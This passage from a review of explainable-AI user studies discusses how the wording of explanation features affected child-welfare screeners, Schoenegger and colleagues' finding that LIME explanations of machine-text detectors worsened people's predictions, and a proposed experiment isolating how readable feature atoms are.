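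Age caused a different problem because the model used the child's age both as a number and as separate yes-or-no features for age groups, such as under 1 and from 1 to 3. One of these features could have a large weight while the number had none, which looked contradictory. The researchers merged related yes-or-no features into categories and added up their contributions. If three age-group features contributed +0.20, −0.05 and 0 to a score, the new list would have a single entry of +0.15. The total would stay the same, but the reader could no longer see the separate effects.

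Zytek and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that the screeners often relied on age groups based on child development, such as infants, toddlers and teenagers. The same kind of interval atom was therefore useful as a category with a familiar name, although it was confusing as one of several overlapping true-or-false statements.

The number of features shown also mattered. The first version displayed all of them, even though many had little or no weight, and at least one participant asked to see only the important ones. The revised version shows ten by default.

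These observations come from people doing realistic work under time pressure, unlike those from the alien experiments. But Zytek and colleagues made the changes in response to comments and did not compare the old and new wording in an experiment. They also didn't measure whether explanations improved decisions, because the synthetic data had no real outcomes. The study gives good reasons for the new wording, but its main measure is what people said helped them.

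### The favourite that misled people

People can find an explanation helpful and still predict a classifier's output incorrectly. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested whether LIME, SHAP and Anchors help people predict whether a detector will label a text as written by a human or a machine. Earlier studies had mostly used tasks such as judging film reviews, where people already know that "terrible" is a bad sign. Few people know which words a detector associates with machines, so they depend more on the explanation.

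The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each of them saw one method and one detector, in four phases:

1. They looked at a set of texts with the detector's decisions.
2. They predicted its decisions on a second set.
3. They saw the first set again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the decisions on the second set again.

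Schoenegger and colleagues paired the texts in the two sets so that their explanations had words in common. Without this overlap, people would have had little chance to apply what they learned. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions before and after participants saw the explanations, and two average ratings from 1 to 5. Participants rated whether they understood why the detector had made a decision, and whether the explanation would help them predict its behaviour.

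| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Understood why | Expected it to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1 | 64.4 | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4 | 69.9 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 77.8 | 3.06 | 2.84 |

LIME had the highest ratings but made people's predictions worse by almost ten percentage points. Predictions got worse with all three detectors. The small gains with SHAP and Anchors could easily be due to chance. The low ratings for Anchors contrast with the 2018 Anchors study, in which most students preferred rules to LIME's weights.

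The fall for LIME was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies. Only 12 people saw each method, and the test compared individual predictions, which are not fully independent because each person made 18 per phase.

The result also doesn't show that people find LIME's atoms harder to read. All three methods explain the detector through words in the text, but they differ in other ways. LIME highlighted ten words, while SHAP gave a weight to every word. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that this difference in length contributed to LIME's result, but they can't confirm this with their design. To keep running times manageable, they also lowered the minimum precision for Anchors from the usual 0.95 to 0.75, so even a rule that met the minimum could be wrong a quarter of the time.

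LIME's weights may have been unreliable. The researchers ran it with 500 or 1,000 samples instead of the default 5,000, and repeated explanations of the same text agreed little better than chance. In another test, they spliced together sentences written by humans and machines and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence that matched the detector's verdict. LIME succeeded 54.6% of the time, while random weights succeeded 56.5%. In the formula above, q may have been low even if r was high, so participants may have understood the highlighted words but learned the wrong lesson from them.

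But better weights might not have been enough. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people could predict a model from artificial weights whose correctness the researchers controlled. Moderately reducing correctness made their predictions worse, and reducing it further changed little. Even with fully correct weights, only some participants predicted the model well.

### Changing only the atoms

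To measure the readability of atoms directly, a study would have to vary the atoms while keeping the classifier and the explanation form fixed. A search found no such study from 2025 or 2026. The UnCLE study, for example, compared explanation forms, not atoms.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They asked people to rate how understandable each column was in two data sets, one about telephone customers and one about smoking. For each data set, they trained one random forest on the five most informative columns and another on the five most understandable columns from a longer list of informative ones. For both forests, SHAP supplied the weights, and the same template turned them into sentences that described numbers as above or below average.

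When people saw both explanations together, they chose the one with the more understandable columns significantly more often than chance. When they rated the explanations separately, its average score was higher, but not significantly. The evaluation collected ratings and preferences but did not test whether people could predict the classifier's output. The forests also used different columns, so the classifier changed along with the atoms. *Improving Explanations* (2026), by the same group, had proposed the approach a few months earlier and left tests of the explanations with users for later.

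Two papers from 2025 address related questions. In *Semantic Regexes*, 24 AI experts interpreted 12 features inside a language model, using descriptions in two formats. The researchers kept the study small because they wanted qualitative insight, so it does not reliably measure accuracy. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* had people predict a text classifier's outputs with and without concept-based explanations, and collected separate ratings of how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanations were. However, it compared whole explanation methods, which can differ in more than their building blocks.

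A simple version of the missing experiment could use the forest data. One group could receive a rule with the atom "standardised elevation is above 0.5" and another the same rule with "elevation is above 3,100 metres". Each group would see elevations in the units its rule uses. Since the two atoms are true of the same patches, any difference in speed or accuracy beyond chance would come from how people read them. The researchers would need about 250 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85% correct. Comparing quartile ranges with learned thresholds would be harder because those atoms also differ in how well they follow the classifier, so the researchers would have to score each answer against both the rule and the classifier.
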